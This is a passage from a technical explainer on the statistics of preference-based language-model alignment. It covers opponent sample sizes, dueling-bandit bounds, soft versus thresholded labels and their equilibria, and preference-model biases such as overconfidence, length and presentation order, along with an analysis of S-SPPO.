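|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 125 | 136 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 499 | 542 |
| 0.02 | 136 | 3,117 | 3,382 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of opponents needed. Miller's sample-size formula for comparing two models has the same structure but gives a larger number, because it is based on finding a statistically significant difference in 80% of experiments, which replaces 2.71 with 7.85.

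Giving both responses the same opponents may make them easier to compare, because it lowers the variance of the difference between their estimated win rates by 2 · Cov(h_a, h_b)/m. The covariance, Cov, is positive if both responses tend to do well against the same opponents. In benchmarks it is usually positive, because models tend to find the same questions hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate questions and one answer per question, two models must differ by about 11 percentage points to be told apart. With shared questions and averaging over many answers, 2 to 4 points are enough. Either change alone only reduces the figure to 8.

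With soft labels, comparing two responses against the same opponent can remove all the variance in the estimated difference between them. Take the mild preferences from the previous section, h(y, y') = 1/2 + 0.2 · (u − u'), where u is the quality of the response and u' that of the opponent. The difference h_a − h_b is 0.2 · (u_a − u_b) whoever the opponent is, so two soft labels against one shared opponent rank the responses without error. With votes, sharing opponents cuts the variance of the difference by little more than 1%, because the two votes are independent once the opponent is fixed and their noise remains.

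With cyclic preferences, the covariance between two responses' win probabilities against the same opponent can be negative. In the running example, C does well against A and badly against B, while A's results are closer to the reverse. With soft probabilities, ranking C above A, a gap of 0.017, takes 339 opponents per response if each response has its own opponents and 512 if they share them. Sharing still requires fewer generated opponents, 512 instead of 678, but more comparisons, 1,024 instead of 678. With sampled votes, ranking them takes 4,857 opponents per response if the opponents are separate and 5,030 if they are shared.

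Asking people to compare the two responses with each other is cheaper but answers a different question. B beats C two times out of three, yet B has the lower win rate. Small groups give this direct comparison a lot of weight. If a group of K responses contains both i and j, the gap between their leave-one-out estimates is

p̂_i − p̂_j = ( 2 · (h(y_i, y_j) − 1/2) + Σ ( h(y_i, y_k) − h(y_j, y_k) ) ) / (K − 1),

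with the sum over the other K − 2 responses. In groups of five that contain both B and C, B's estimate averages 0.504 and C's 0.483, which is the wrong order. C comes out ahead on average only from K = 7. A single small group is therefore a poor basis for ranking its members.

### Known bounds from dueling bandits

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem called dueling bandits. An algorithm repeatedly chooses two options, called arms, and receives one vote on which is better. The Borda score of an arm is its probability of beating another arm chosen uniformly at random. If the arms are responses, this is a response's win rate against a policy that gives all responses equal probability, except that the win rate also includes the response's tie with itself.

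*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya et al., 2015) describes how to estimate an arm's Borda score by dueling it with random opponents and counting the wins, which is the one-vote-per-opponent estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, 32 · ln(n/δ) duels for each of n arms are enough to keep every estimate from being more than 1/8 too high, with probability at least 1 − δ, and the same count works for estimates that are too low. For five arms and δ = 0.05, this is 148 duels per arm. Covering errors in both directions at once raises the count to 170.

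Finding the best arm takes more when the scores are close. Let s_1 be the highest Borda score and s_i the score of arm i. Up to logarithmic factors, a number of duels proportional to

Σ 1 / (s_1 − s_i)², with the sum over all arms but the best,

is sufficient. Jamieson and colleagues prove that it is also necessary for algorithms that know nothing about the preferences in advance. Their lower bound holds for at least four arms whose pairwise probabilities all lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and it equals the sum times ln(1/(2δ))/90. With five arms, a gap of 0.05 to each of the other four and δ = 0.05, the bound is only 41 duels, far below the 542 per response in the table above. The factor 1/90 comes from the proof technique, so the bound is informative about how the count grows as the gaps shrink and much less so about its size.

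Knowing how the preferences are structured can greatly reduce the number of duels needed. Jamieson and colleagues construct a case in which two strong arms have nearly equal Borda scores and differ mainly in how they fare against a few opponents. An algorithm that uses this structure can find the best among n arms with a number of duels proportional to n log n, while one that does not needs on the order of n². In two datasets of web search results, they found that duels with a small set of well-chosen opponents were enough to tell the best arm from another. Their algorithm draws one random opponent at a time, compares it with every arm still in contention and drops arms that are clearly worse. Using it with a language model would require a fixed pool of opponents, because a policy almost never gives the same long response twice.

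Fewer votes are needed if a nearly best response is good enough. Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues show in *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* that, without any assumptions about the preferences, finding one of n arms with approximately the highest Borda score takes a number of comparisons proportional to n, and approximately ranking all the arms takes a number proportional to n log n. For a fixed tolerance, the number of votes per response therefore does not grow with the number of candidates if only the best one matters, and grows in proportion to log n if the whole ranking matters.

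*Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (2020) counts every poor choice of arm as a loss and measures the total against always choosing the best arm. With n arms and a gap of Δ, the smallest achievable loss is about n/Δ², up to logarithmic factors, compared with about n/Δ for ordinary bandits, which observe a reward for each arm directly. The Borda winner may owe its position entirely to its results against weak arms, so an algorithm has to keep choosing weak arms to find it. Nash-seeking training avoids much of this loss because it draws opponents from the current policy, and weak responses that the policy rarely gives also have little weight in the win rate.

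## How rounding probabilities to 0 or 1 changes the equilibrium

Researchers use "hard label" for both a sampled vote, which averages h, and a preference model's probability rounded to 0 or 1. If h = 0.7, the rounded label is always 1. Averaging more comparisons reduces the noise in sampled votes but does not correct the error from rounding.

### Votes, thresholded labels and majorities

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The current policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The last column of the table shows the average that thresholded labels approach as the number of opponents grows, if a response's tie with itself still counts as one half.

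| Response | Probability under π_t | True win rate | Average vote | Average thresholded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For A, the true win rate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, while the thresholded average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.45. Training on thresholded labels therefore makes A less likely and B more likely, the reverse of the correct update. With more sampled opponents, training makes this mistake more reliably.

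Thresholding removes the vote noise, but it can increase the noise from the choice of opponent. For example, it moves A's results against C and B further apart, from 0.4 and 0.9 to 0 and 1. Against one random opponent, the variance of A's result is 0.046 with soft labels, 0.173 with thresholded labels and 0.244 with votes.

Many preference datasets store only a winner and a loser for each pair, so the data often do not show whether a label is a vote or thresholded. If a person picked the winner, the label is a vote. If a preference model scored the pair and a program recorded the response more likely to win as the winner, the label is thresholded. If a language model judged the pair, the label is a vote when the verdict was sampled from the model's probabilities, and thresholded when the judge always gives its most likely verdict.

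The majority vote of several annotators is more biased than a single vote but less biased than rounding the true probability. If each annotator independently prefers the better response with probability h = 0.6, the majority of three prefers it with probability 0.648. With h = 0.9, that probability is 0.972. Both figures approach 1 as the number of votes grows. Storing the average of the three votes avoids this bias without requiring more votes.

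### Why votes leave the expected gradient unchanged

Let z be the label of a comparison between y and y', whether a soft label, a vote or a thresholded label. Let ℓ(y) be the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_t(y)). With one opponent, the SPPO loss for y is (ℓ(y) − η(z − 1/2))², and its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

2 · ( ℓ(y) − η(z − 1/2) ) · ∇ℓ(y).

The gradient is linear in the label z, so averaging it over random votes replaces z with its mean, h. The same holds when z is an average over several opponents. A thresholded label has a different mean, so it shifts the expected gradient. For h = 0.6 and η = 1000, thresholding raises the regression target from 100 to 500.

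Using votes instead of soft labels changes the value of the loss. Expanding the square gives a term η²(z − 1/2)², which does not depend on the policy and so does not affect the gradient. At the start of a round, when ℓ(y) = 0, the loss for a response with h = 0.6 is 10,000 with a soft label and 250,000 with a vote. Training cannot remove this difference, so loss curves for soft labels and votes are not comparable.

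The argument also relies on SPPO replacing log Z with the constant η/2. Wu and colleagues also describe a version that estimates Z by averaging exp(η p̂) over sampled responses, and the exponential is not linear in the label. If all responses are equally good and η = 10, log Z is 5. If each win rate comes from a single vote, about half the terms in the average are e^10 and half are 1, so the estimate of log Z is about 9.3 and the targets are on average 4.3 too low. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of a gradient, also makes the update nonlinear in the label.

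Identity preference optimization, or IPO, compares a policy with a fixed opponent policy μ. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out, it maximizes the average pairwise probability against μ minus τ times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Here ℓ(y) is the log-ratio to that reference. Training uses pairs of a winner and a loser, and the loss is the square of the gap between their log-ratios minus 1/(2τ). In terms of the label, with d = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'), this is

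( d − (z − 1/2)/τ )²,

because swapping winner and loser changes the sign of both terms. The gradient is again linear in z. If both responses in each pair come from μ, the regression even does the averaging over opponents by itself. The best-fitting log-ratio is p(y)/τ plus a constant, where p(y) is the win rate against μ. With thresholded labels, p(y) becomes the share of μ's responses that y beats by majority.

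The cross-entropy loss, −z · log q − (1 − z) · log(1 − q), is linear in the label z, and its expected value is lowest when the prediction q equals the average label. Munos and colleagues can therefore fit a preference model to individual human choices, each labeled 0 or 1, and still get probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the policy by setting q = 1/(1 + e^(−d/η)).

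| Loss | What it fits | Soft labels or votes, h = 0.6 | Thresholded labels, h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | log-ratio of one response | 0.1η | 0.5η |
| IPO | gap between two log-ratios | 0.1/τ | 0.5/τ |
| Cross-entropy | predicted probability | 0.6 | 1 |
| DPO | gap between two log-ratios | 0.41η | no finite value |

In the last row, the gap for an isolated pair keeps growing as long as training continues, because no finite gap gives a predicted probability of exactly 1.

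### Rounding perfect probabilities

Xia and Wainwright (2024), in *Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training*, give a thought experiment in which rounding does harm even when the probabilities are exactly right. The task is to predict a 0/1 outcome Y from an input X, with a helper variable W available only during training. Estimating a win rate has the same structure if X is the response, W the opponent and Y the result of the comparison.

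In Xia and Wainwright's example, W is 1 with probability h_W(X), a hidden variable Z is 1 with probability h_Z(X), and Y is 1 only if both are. Someone who knows the exact probability of Y given X and W could round it at one half, or draw a 0/1 label that is 1 with that probability. The drawn labels average h_W · h_Z, which is the true average of Y given X, but the rounded labels average h_W when h_Z is at least one half and 0 otherwise. With h_W = 1 and h_Z = 0.55, the rounded labels average 1 instead of 0.55. They call the drawn labels "stochastic soft labels", but these are sampled votes.

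In a simulation with 1,000 data points, only 200 had true outcomes, and one model labeled the other 800 for a second model. The final predictions were further from the true probabilities when the labels were rounded, and the gap was widest when h_Z was near one half.

Xia and Wainwright add that rounding may still help accuracy, which depends only on whether a prediction falls on the right side of one half. They saw a small benefit of this kind in real data. Nash-seeking training needs the win rate itself, so their warning about calibration applies to it more directly than this exception does.

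### The game that thresholded labels define

If every comparison returns a thresholded label, the multiplicative-weights update's guarantee for the average policy still holds, but it applies to the game whose payoffs are the thresholded labels. That game can have a different equilibrium from the game whose payoffs are the original probabilities.

In the cycle above, the equilibrium on the probabilities gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Each response then has a win rate of exactly one half against it:

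- A: (0.5 + 0.9 + 4 × 0.4) / 6 = 1/2
- B: (0.1 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.6) / 6 = 1/2
- C: (0.6 + 0.4 + 4 × 0.5) / 6 = 1/2

With thresholded labels, each of the three responses beats one other, loses to one and ties with itself. Each scores (1 + 0 + 1/2) / 3 = 1/2 against the policy that picks each response one third of the time, so that policy is the equilibrium.

In a cycle of three, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the highest probability because A beats B by 0.4, while the other two margins are only 0.1. A policy that often gave B would lose heavily to A, and C beats A. When all three margins are equal, as in the earlier example where each response beats the next with probability 2/3, rounding does not change the equilibrium.

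Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study the general case, where the payoff is Ψ(h) for some function Ψ. Thresholding is one choice of Ψ. Another is the log-odds, log(h/(1 − h)), which reproduces ordinary reward maximization when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Ψ may also be random. A vote, for example, is a random payoff with average h, so using it leaves the equilibrium unchanged. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that work on IPO uses a similar family of functions, in which IPO is the case Ψ(h) = h. The next table gives the equilibrium of the cycle for four payoffs and the highest true win rate any response has against each equilibrium.

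| Payoff | A | B | C | Highest true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability h | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Majority of three votes | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.615 | 0.516 |
| Log-odds of h | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.730 | 0.519 |
| Thresholded label | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

A policy trained to the thresholded equilibrium loses to A 60% of the time. Conversely, someone who checks the correct equilibrium with a thresholding judge will find that B beats it 75% of the time, and may wrongly conclude that training has failed.

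With more responses, thresholding can give positive probability to responses that the true equilibrium excludes. Suppose there are five responses, numbered 1 to 5, and each beats the next two in circular order. The equilibrium on thresholded labels gives each response probability 1/5. Now suppose that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 4, and 4 beats 1, each with probability 0.9. Response 3 loses to 1 and to 2 with probability 0.9 and beats 4 with probability 0.6. Response 5 beats 1 and 2 with probability 0.55 each and loses to 4 with probability 0.9. The equilibrium on these probabilities gives 1, 2 and 4 probability 1/3 each. It excludes 3 and 5, whose win rates against it are 0.27 and 0.40, while the thresholded equilibrium gives them a combined probability of 40%.

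### Margins and majority directions in voting theory

Voting theorists have known both equilibria for decades. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (Frank and Lederer, 2024) traces two kinds of "maximal lottery" to work by Peter Fishburn in 1984, where a lottery is a probability distribution over the candidates. A C2 maximal lottery depends on how many voters prefer one candidate to another, and no other lottery gets more votes than it on average when the two are compared. A C1 maximal lottery depends only on which candidate the majority prefers in each pair. When it is compared with any other lottery, its candidate is at least as likely to be the majority's choice as the other lottery's candidate is. C2 corresponds to the game on h, and C1 to the game on thresholded labels.

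*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) equates maximal lotteries computed from margins with the Nash equilibria of the game whose payoffs are those margins. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make the same link for language models in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their payoff is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, 2h − 1, which is twice the margin, so the equilibrium is the same. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that cases with several such lotteries are negligible, and that an odd number of voters with strict preferences always gives exactly one. The majority-direction game also has a unique equilibrium when there are no ties, according to *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013).

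Frank and Lederer measure what a voting rule loses by ignoring the size of the majorities. In their model, voters and candidates are points in a space, a voter's cost is the distance to the winner, and the rule uses only the voters' rankings. The metric distortion of a rule is the worst possible ratio of its expected total cost to the lowest achievable total cost. It is 3 for C2 maximal lotteries, which use the size of each majority, and 4 for C1 maximal lotteries, which use only its direction. No rule that uses only majority directions can guarantee less than 4 when the number of candidates is unlimited. In their simulations, the average distortion of the rules was similar and well below these limits. Rounding therefore increases the worst-case distortion but often has little effect, at least for voters who fit the distance model.

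### The case for thresholding

One advantage of thresholding is that it does not depend on how a preference model scales its probabilities. Suppose a model predicts the winner of each pair in the cycle correctly, but gives A a 0.55 probability of beating B and C a 0.95 probability of beating A. The equilibrium computed from the model's probabilities puts weights of 1/6, 3/4 and 1/12 on A, B and C, and A's true win rate against it is 0.79. The thresholded equilibrium is much better, since A's true win rate against it is only 0.60. Frank and Lederer likewise describe C1 maximal lotteries as robust to small changes in voters' preferences.

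Rounding helps only if the model distorts some pairs much more than others. If the model shrinks every margin by the same factor, the equilibrium computed from the probabilities does not move. If it is overconfident and doubles all the log-odds, the equilibrium of the cycle moves to 0.22, 0.22 and 0.56, and A has a true win rate of 0.53 against that mixture. Multiplying the log-odds by larger factors pushes the probabilities closer to 0 or 1, so rounding is equivalent to extreme overconfidence about every pair.

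Rounding also magnifies errors near one half. If h(C, A) drops from 0.51 to 0.49, A beats both other responses, and both equilibria jump to giving A every time. The equilibrium on the probabilities changes smoothly, as in the example of Munos and colleagues, only while no margin changes sign. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) responds to this sensitivity by optimizing the worst case over a set of plausible populations. But a policy at the old equilibrium on the probabilities would lose little from the change, since A's win rate against it is only 0.516, compared with 0.637 against the old thresholded equilibrium.

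The other argument for thresholding is that it does not change the equilibrium when one response beats every other. Any policy that sometimes gives a different response then loses to the winner more than half the time, even if the winner beats each alternative only narrowly. Shi and colleagues prove that when each win probability h is replaced by Ψ(h), the equilibrium consists of the winner alone if and only if Ψ(h) < Ψ(1/2) for every h below one half and Ψ(h) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every h above it. Thresholding meets this condition as long as a tie does not count as a loss. Shi and colleagues also show that when no response beats every other, the thresholded equilibrium mixes several responses, all from the smallest group whose members beat everything outside it. A preference model's errors also act as a function Ψ, so the equilibrium is still the winner alone if the model identifies the favored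 response in every pair.

That result describes the end of training, but developers stop earlier or penalize distance from a reference policy. Suppose IPO starts from a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability, and samples opponents from it. With 1/τ = 10 and h(A, B) = 0.51, the best policy gives A 52.5% of the time, and thresholding the labels raises this to 99.3%. Rounding treats a 51% preference as certain, so the policy loses almost all its variety even though 49% of people don't share that preference.

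Rounding each person's probability before averaging can change the winner. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B with probability 0.55, and the other 40% choose B with probability 0.95. Then h(A, B) is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, and B wins. If each person instead always picked the response they lean toward, A would win with 0.6. Brodkey and colleagues note more generally that fully deterministic choices no longer show how strongly people care. In their model, each person values responses between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably they pick the one they value more. The best fixed policy can be up to 1.08 times as valuable to users as the Nash-trained one when β = 1, and up to 5 times when β = 10.

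## Errors of the preference model that more samples do not remove

Most of the calculations so far assumed that the preference model's probabilities are correct. A real, imperfect model returns a probability h_M(y, y'), whose average over opponents y' from π_t is p_M(y). As the number of sampled opponents grows, the estimate converges to p_M(y). The difference between p_M(y) and the true win rate p(y) is the model's bias for that response.

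### Where extra opponents stop helping

The error of an estimate p̂ is the sum of p̂ − p_M, which comes from sampling and averages zero, and p_M − p, which is fixed. Squaring the sum and averaging over repeated samples removes the cross term:

mean squared error = (p_M − p)² + σ²/m.

Here σ² is the opponent noise for soft labels, and the opponent noise plus the vote noise for votes sampled from the model's probabilities. The two terms are equal at m = σ²/(p_M − p)².

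Suppose the model gives a response a probability of 0.6 against half of its opponents and 0.8 against the rest, while the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.75. The bias is 0.05, and its square is 0.0025. With m sampled opponents, soft labels have a variance of 0.01/m, so bias and sampling noise contribute equally to the mean squared error at 4 opponents. Votes have a variance of 0.21/m, so this happens at 84 opponents. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) and adds votes from people, which have no bias.

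| Opponents | Soft labels from the model | Votes sampled from the model | Votes from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.461 | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.235 | 0.238 |
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| 84 | 0.051 | 0.071 | 0.052 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.024 |

Once the two terms are equal, adding opponents can reduce the typical error by at most a factor of 1.41. With soft labels and a bias of this size, groups of five already reach that point.

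Sampling more opponents does not remove a preference model's error when it comes from a property of the response itself, such as its length or tone, because the error has the same sign against most opponents. If the model is instead off by 0.1 on every pair, up or down at random, the errors cancel over many opponents and act as extra opponent noise.

If the model's probabilities satisfy h_M(y, y') + h_M(y', y) = 1, then p_M averages one half over the policy's responses, as p does. The biases therefore average to zero under the policy, so a model that overrates some responses underrates others. Training moves probability from the underrated responses to the overrated ones.

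### Overconfidence

A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people prefer each response. Among the pairs for which it returns 0.8, for example, people should prefer the first response in 80%. An overconfident model returns probabilities too close to 0 or 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls fine-tuned transformers, the type of network behind most preference models, "almost universally overconfident".

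The effect of overconfidence on a win rate depends on the opponents. Suppose the preference model doubles all the log-odds. A response with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 of beating two equally likely opponents then gets 0.69 and 0.94, and its win rate rises from 0.70 to 0.82. With soft labels, this bias exceeds the sampling noise with two or more sampled opponents. A response with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 gets 0.06 and 0.94, so its win rate stays at 0.5, without bias. But its variance across opponents rises from 0.09 to 0.19, so the same precision takes about twice as many opponents.

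The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by group size. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 26.7% on the RewardBench benchmark for Qwen-2.5-32B, a general language model. Two models of the same size that the researchers trained to give probabilistic ratings had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. These errors are for predictions of whether a response is bad, normal or good, so they only suggest how far off pairwise probabilities might be.

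Platt scaling can reduce miscalibration with little computation. It passes the difference d between two responses' scores through 1/(1 + e^−(a·d + c)) and fits a and c to labeled pairs. *WildReward* (2026) fitted them on half of a benchmark and measured a calibration error of 2.8% on the other half. For a Nash-seeking method, c should be zero, because swapping the responses turns d into −d and the two probabilities then sum to 1 only if c = 0. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that every labeled pair is equivalent to its flipped copy with the opposite label, so a correct calibration curve must be symmetric about one half.

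According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the same reward score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, and a calibration fitted on an early policy can go out of date as training changes the responses. Munos and colleagues argue that changes in the policy affect pairwise models less than scoring models, because with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a pairwise model learns h, which does not depend on which policy wrote the responses. They concede that with finite data the model is accurate only where there were enough comparisons.

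Benchmark calibration also measures something slightly different from the accuracy of win rates. Benchmarks such as the one *WildReward* used label one response in each pair as better, so a model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it is 80% sure, it picks the labeled response 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration the same way on the task of picking the best of four responses. A win rate depends on the share of people who prefer each response, and people may still disagree about a response that is clearly better by a benchmark's criteria. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses that share as its target and estimates it from annotators' votes on each pair. As with the SPPO loss, the noise in those votes only adds a constant to the measured error.

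A preference model can be calibrated on average and still give wrong win rates for individual responses. For example, a model that returns one half for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the responses within each pair are in random order, but it gives every response a win rate of one half.

### Length

Suppose a preference model adds 0.05 to the longer response's probability of winning. A response longer than 90% of the policy's output gains 0.05 against those opponents and loses 0.05 against the other 10%, so its estimated win rate is 0.04 too high on average. With η = 1000, SPPO's regression target for that response is then 40 too high on average. Sampling more opponents reduces the noise in the estimate but not this bias.

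The advantage depends on length relative to the opponents, so it persists as responses get longer. In the next round the opponents are longer too, and the longest responses still get the bonus. In this example, responses stop growing only when longer ones lose more in quality than they gain from the bonus.

The SPPO experiments are consistent with PairRM favoring longer responses, but they don't prove it. In Chen and colleagues' evaluation, average response length rose over three rounds of SPPO by 41% for Mistral-7B and 8% for Llama-3-8B. The longer responses may have been better, and nobody compared PairRM with human votes on responses of matched quality.

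AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark behind these figures, has a language model judge compare each response with one from GPT-4 Turbo. It reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one. Chen and colleagues designed S-SPPO to correct PairRM's overconfidence. On Llama-3-8B, it improves on SPPO by 5.4 points in the raw win rate (52.19 against 46.84) but by only 2.7 points with length control. Its responses are 7% longer than SPPO's, so the correction evidently does not remove whatever makes responses longer.

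### Presentation order

A pairwise model reads one response before the other, and its judgment may depend on which comes first. This can happen with the preference model that Munos and colleagues suggest, which starts from a language model asked to choose between "answer 1" and "answer 2". *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges with the pairs in their original order and with every pair flipped. On one instruction-following benchmark, the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8 in one order and 29.6 in the other, an average of 52.7, which is barely above chance.

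Write f(y, y') for the probability the model gives to y when it reads y first. The repair is to ask both ways and average:

h_avg(y, y') = ( f(y, y') + 1 − f(y', y) ) / 2.

Swapping y and y' gives ( f(y', y) + 1 − f(y, y') ) / 2. The f terms cancel when this is added to the original expression, so the two sum to exactly 1 regardless of the model's order effect. The formula also gives one half when a response is compared with itself.

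Averaging the model's outputs over both orders restores the identity but not necessarily the true h. If the first position adds a fixed amount to the probability, the average removes it exactly. But if the first position multiplies the odds by 4 and the true h is 0.8, the model returns 0.94 for y in first position and implies 0.50 in second, which average 0.72. Averaging the log-odds would recover 0.8 and also satisfy the identity. Which average to use depends on how position affects the model's output, which a trainer can test on a sample of pairs.

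*SCOPE* (2026), a method for language-model judges, uses the plain average and calls it "bias-neutral". It then accepts only verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold, chosen from labeled data to keep the error rate within a set limit. This makes sense for getting reliable verdicts, but dropping uncertain comparisons would bias a win rate. If a response had win probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 in two comparisons, dropping the first would raise its estimated win rate from 70% to 80%.

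Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls to the preference model, from 10 to 20 for a group of five responses, but the language model doesn't have to generate anything extra. Randomizing the order of each pair adds no calls, but it adds noise. With eight calls, a trainer could compare a response with four opponents in both orders or with eight opponents in one random order each. For the response with 0.6 and 0.8, using both orders is better if a swap typically changes the probability by more than 0.2, and it also requires only half as many opponents.

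A fixed order is worse than either. Suppose a program compares each pair in a group once, always shows the response with the lower index first, and sets the reverse probability to one minus the result. The identity then holds by construction, so checking the sums would not reveal the error. If the first position adds a to a response's win probability, the estimate for response 1, which is first in all its comparisons, is too high by a, and the estimate for the last response is too low by a. Because the numbering is random, this error is noise that favors no particular kind of response. Its standard deviation is about 0.71a at K = 5 and never falls below about 0.58a, however large the group.

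Models vary widely in how often they change their answer when the order of the two options is reversed. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models which of two edited images from the MMRB2 benchmark better carried out an editing instruction, once with the images in each order.

| Model | Accuracy, both orders averaged | Pairs with a different winner after the swap |
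|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

Qwen3.5-9B chose a different image in 54.7% of pairs when the order of the images was swapped, more than the 50% expected from two independent coin tosses. Its accuracy was almost the same in the two orders, 51.3% and 51.5%, so comparing the two accuracies would not have revealed this inconsistency.

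As Bai and colleagues note, a pair with contradictory verdicts always contributes 50% to the averaged accuracy. Excluding these pairs, accuracy is 53% for Qwen3.5-9B, which is close to chance, and about 71% for each of the other two models. The 72-billion-parameter model therefore has a higher averaged accuracy than Qwen3-VL-8B mostly because its verdicts contradict each other less often.

These verdicts come from general-purpose models judging images, so the rates are little evidence of how PairRM behaves on text. They do show how much information order averaging can lose. If the labels are 0/1 verdicts, each contradictory pair averages to one half, and more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's comparisons would become ties.

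### S-SPPO: pulling targets toward one half

Chen and colleagues examine the judge's overconfidence when it compares similar responses. They plotted the similarity S between the best and worst response in each group against the margin of SPPO's estimated win rates. S is the cosine between the two responses' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), with negative values set to zero. Margins should shrink toward zero as S approaches 1, but with PairRM as the judge they stayed large even when S was above 0.9. The pattern was the same with three different embedding models. The paper's conference summary describes the judge as confidently picking an arbitrary winner between answers that mean the same thing.

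Similar embeddings do not guarantee equal quality, though. Chen and colleagues point out that one negation sign can change the meaning of a mathematical answer without changing its embedding much. They compared PairRM's margins with embeddings, but without human votes on the same pairs, it is unclear how many of the large margins are mistakes.

S-SPPO has two parts. The first, label calibration, moves the estimated win rate p̃ of each response toward one half:

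p_c(y_i) = 1/2 + (1 − S_i) · ( p̃(y_i) − 1/2 ),

where S_i is the average similarity of y_i to the other K − 1 responses. In the version that Chen and colleagues run, S_i is simply the similarity S between the best and worst responses.

Whether the shrinkage reduces the error depends on the true margin. Suppose a pair has S = 0.9 and η = 1000. If people are indifferent and the model reports a margin of 0.05, calibration cuts the error in the target from 50 to 5. If the true margin is 0.20 and the model reports 0.25, calibration lowers the target from 250 to 25. The correct target is 200, so an overestimate of 50 becomes an underestimate of 175. Chen and colleagues correctly answer that calibration never reverses the direction of an update, so the worst outcome is a weak signal. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 78.9% when trained with S-SPPO and 78.2%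 with SPPO, so the weaker signal did no visible harm there.

The second part, representation calibration, addresses a side effect that Chen and colleagues expect from the first. If many targets are close to zero, the language model may stop distinguishing between similar responses internally. They therefore add to the loss λ times the dot product of the model's normalized final hidden states for the two responses, which pushes the two states apart.

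The paper's convergence proof covers a slightly different procedure, which shrinks each pairwise margin by its own factor, 1 − S_ij. This preserves h(y, y') + h(y', y) = 1 if PairRM's probabilities already satisfy it, so SPPO's guarantee for the average policy carries over. The formula above shrinks the averaged margin instead, which can give a very different result. Suppose a response ties with a near-copy (S = 0.9) and beats a very different response (S = 0.1) with probability 0.9. Its average margin is 0.20. Pairwise shrinkage gives 0.18, while the formula gives 0.10, because the near-copy's similarity also discounts the win over the other response.

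Even the pairwise version converges to the equilibrium of the calibrated game. In the cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, a similarity of 0.8 between A and B, and zero for the other pairs, lowers C's equilibrium probability from 1/3 to 1/11. If the original 2/3 was correct, A's true win rate against the new equilibrium is 0.56. A further result bounds how far representation calibration can move the equilibrium by 2λ times the largest possible size of the added term. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, and dot products of up to 1, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no win rate exceeds 1.

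### What the ablation shows

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for three rounds, and for Llama they also tested each part of S-SPPO separately. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Label calibration | Representation calibration | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Yes | No | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
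| No | Yes | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

After three rounds, label calibration alone adds 1.4 points and the two parts together add 2.7. The gain from label calibration alone is largest in the first round, at 2.7 points. This decline fits poorly with the claim that overconfident targets gradually destabilize training, because the gain should then grow over the rounds.

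The evidence for instability itself is mixed. For Llama, SPPO's score fell over the three rounds from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts. S-SPPO's scores rose on both. For Mistral, however, SPPO improved on both tests with the same judge, and its AlpacaEval results improved in every round for both models.

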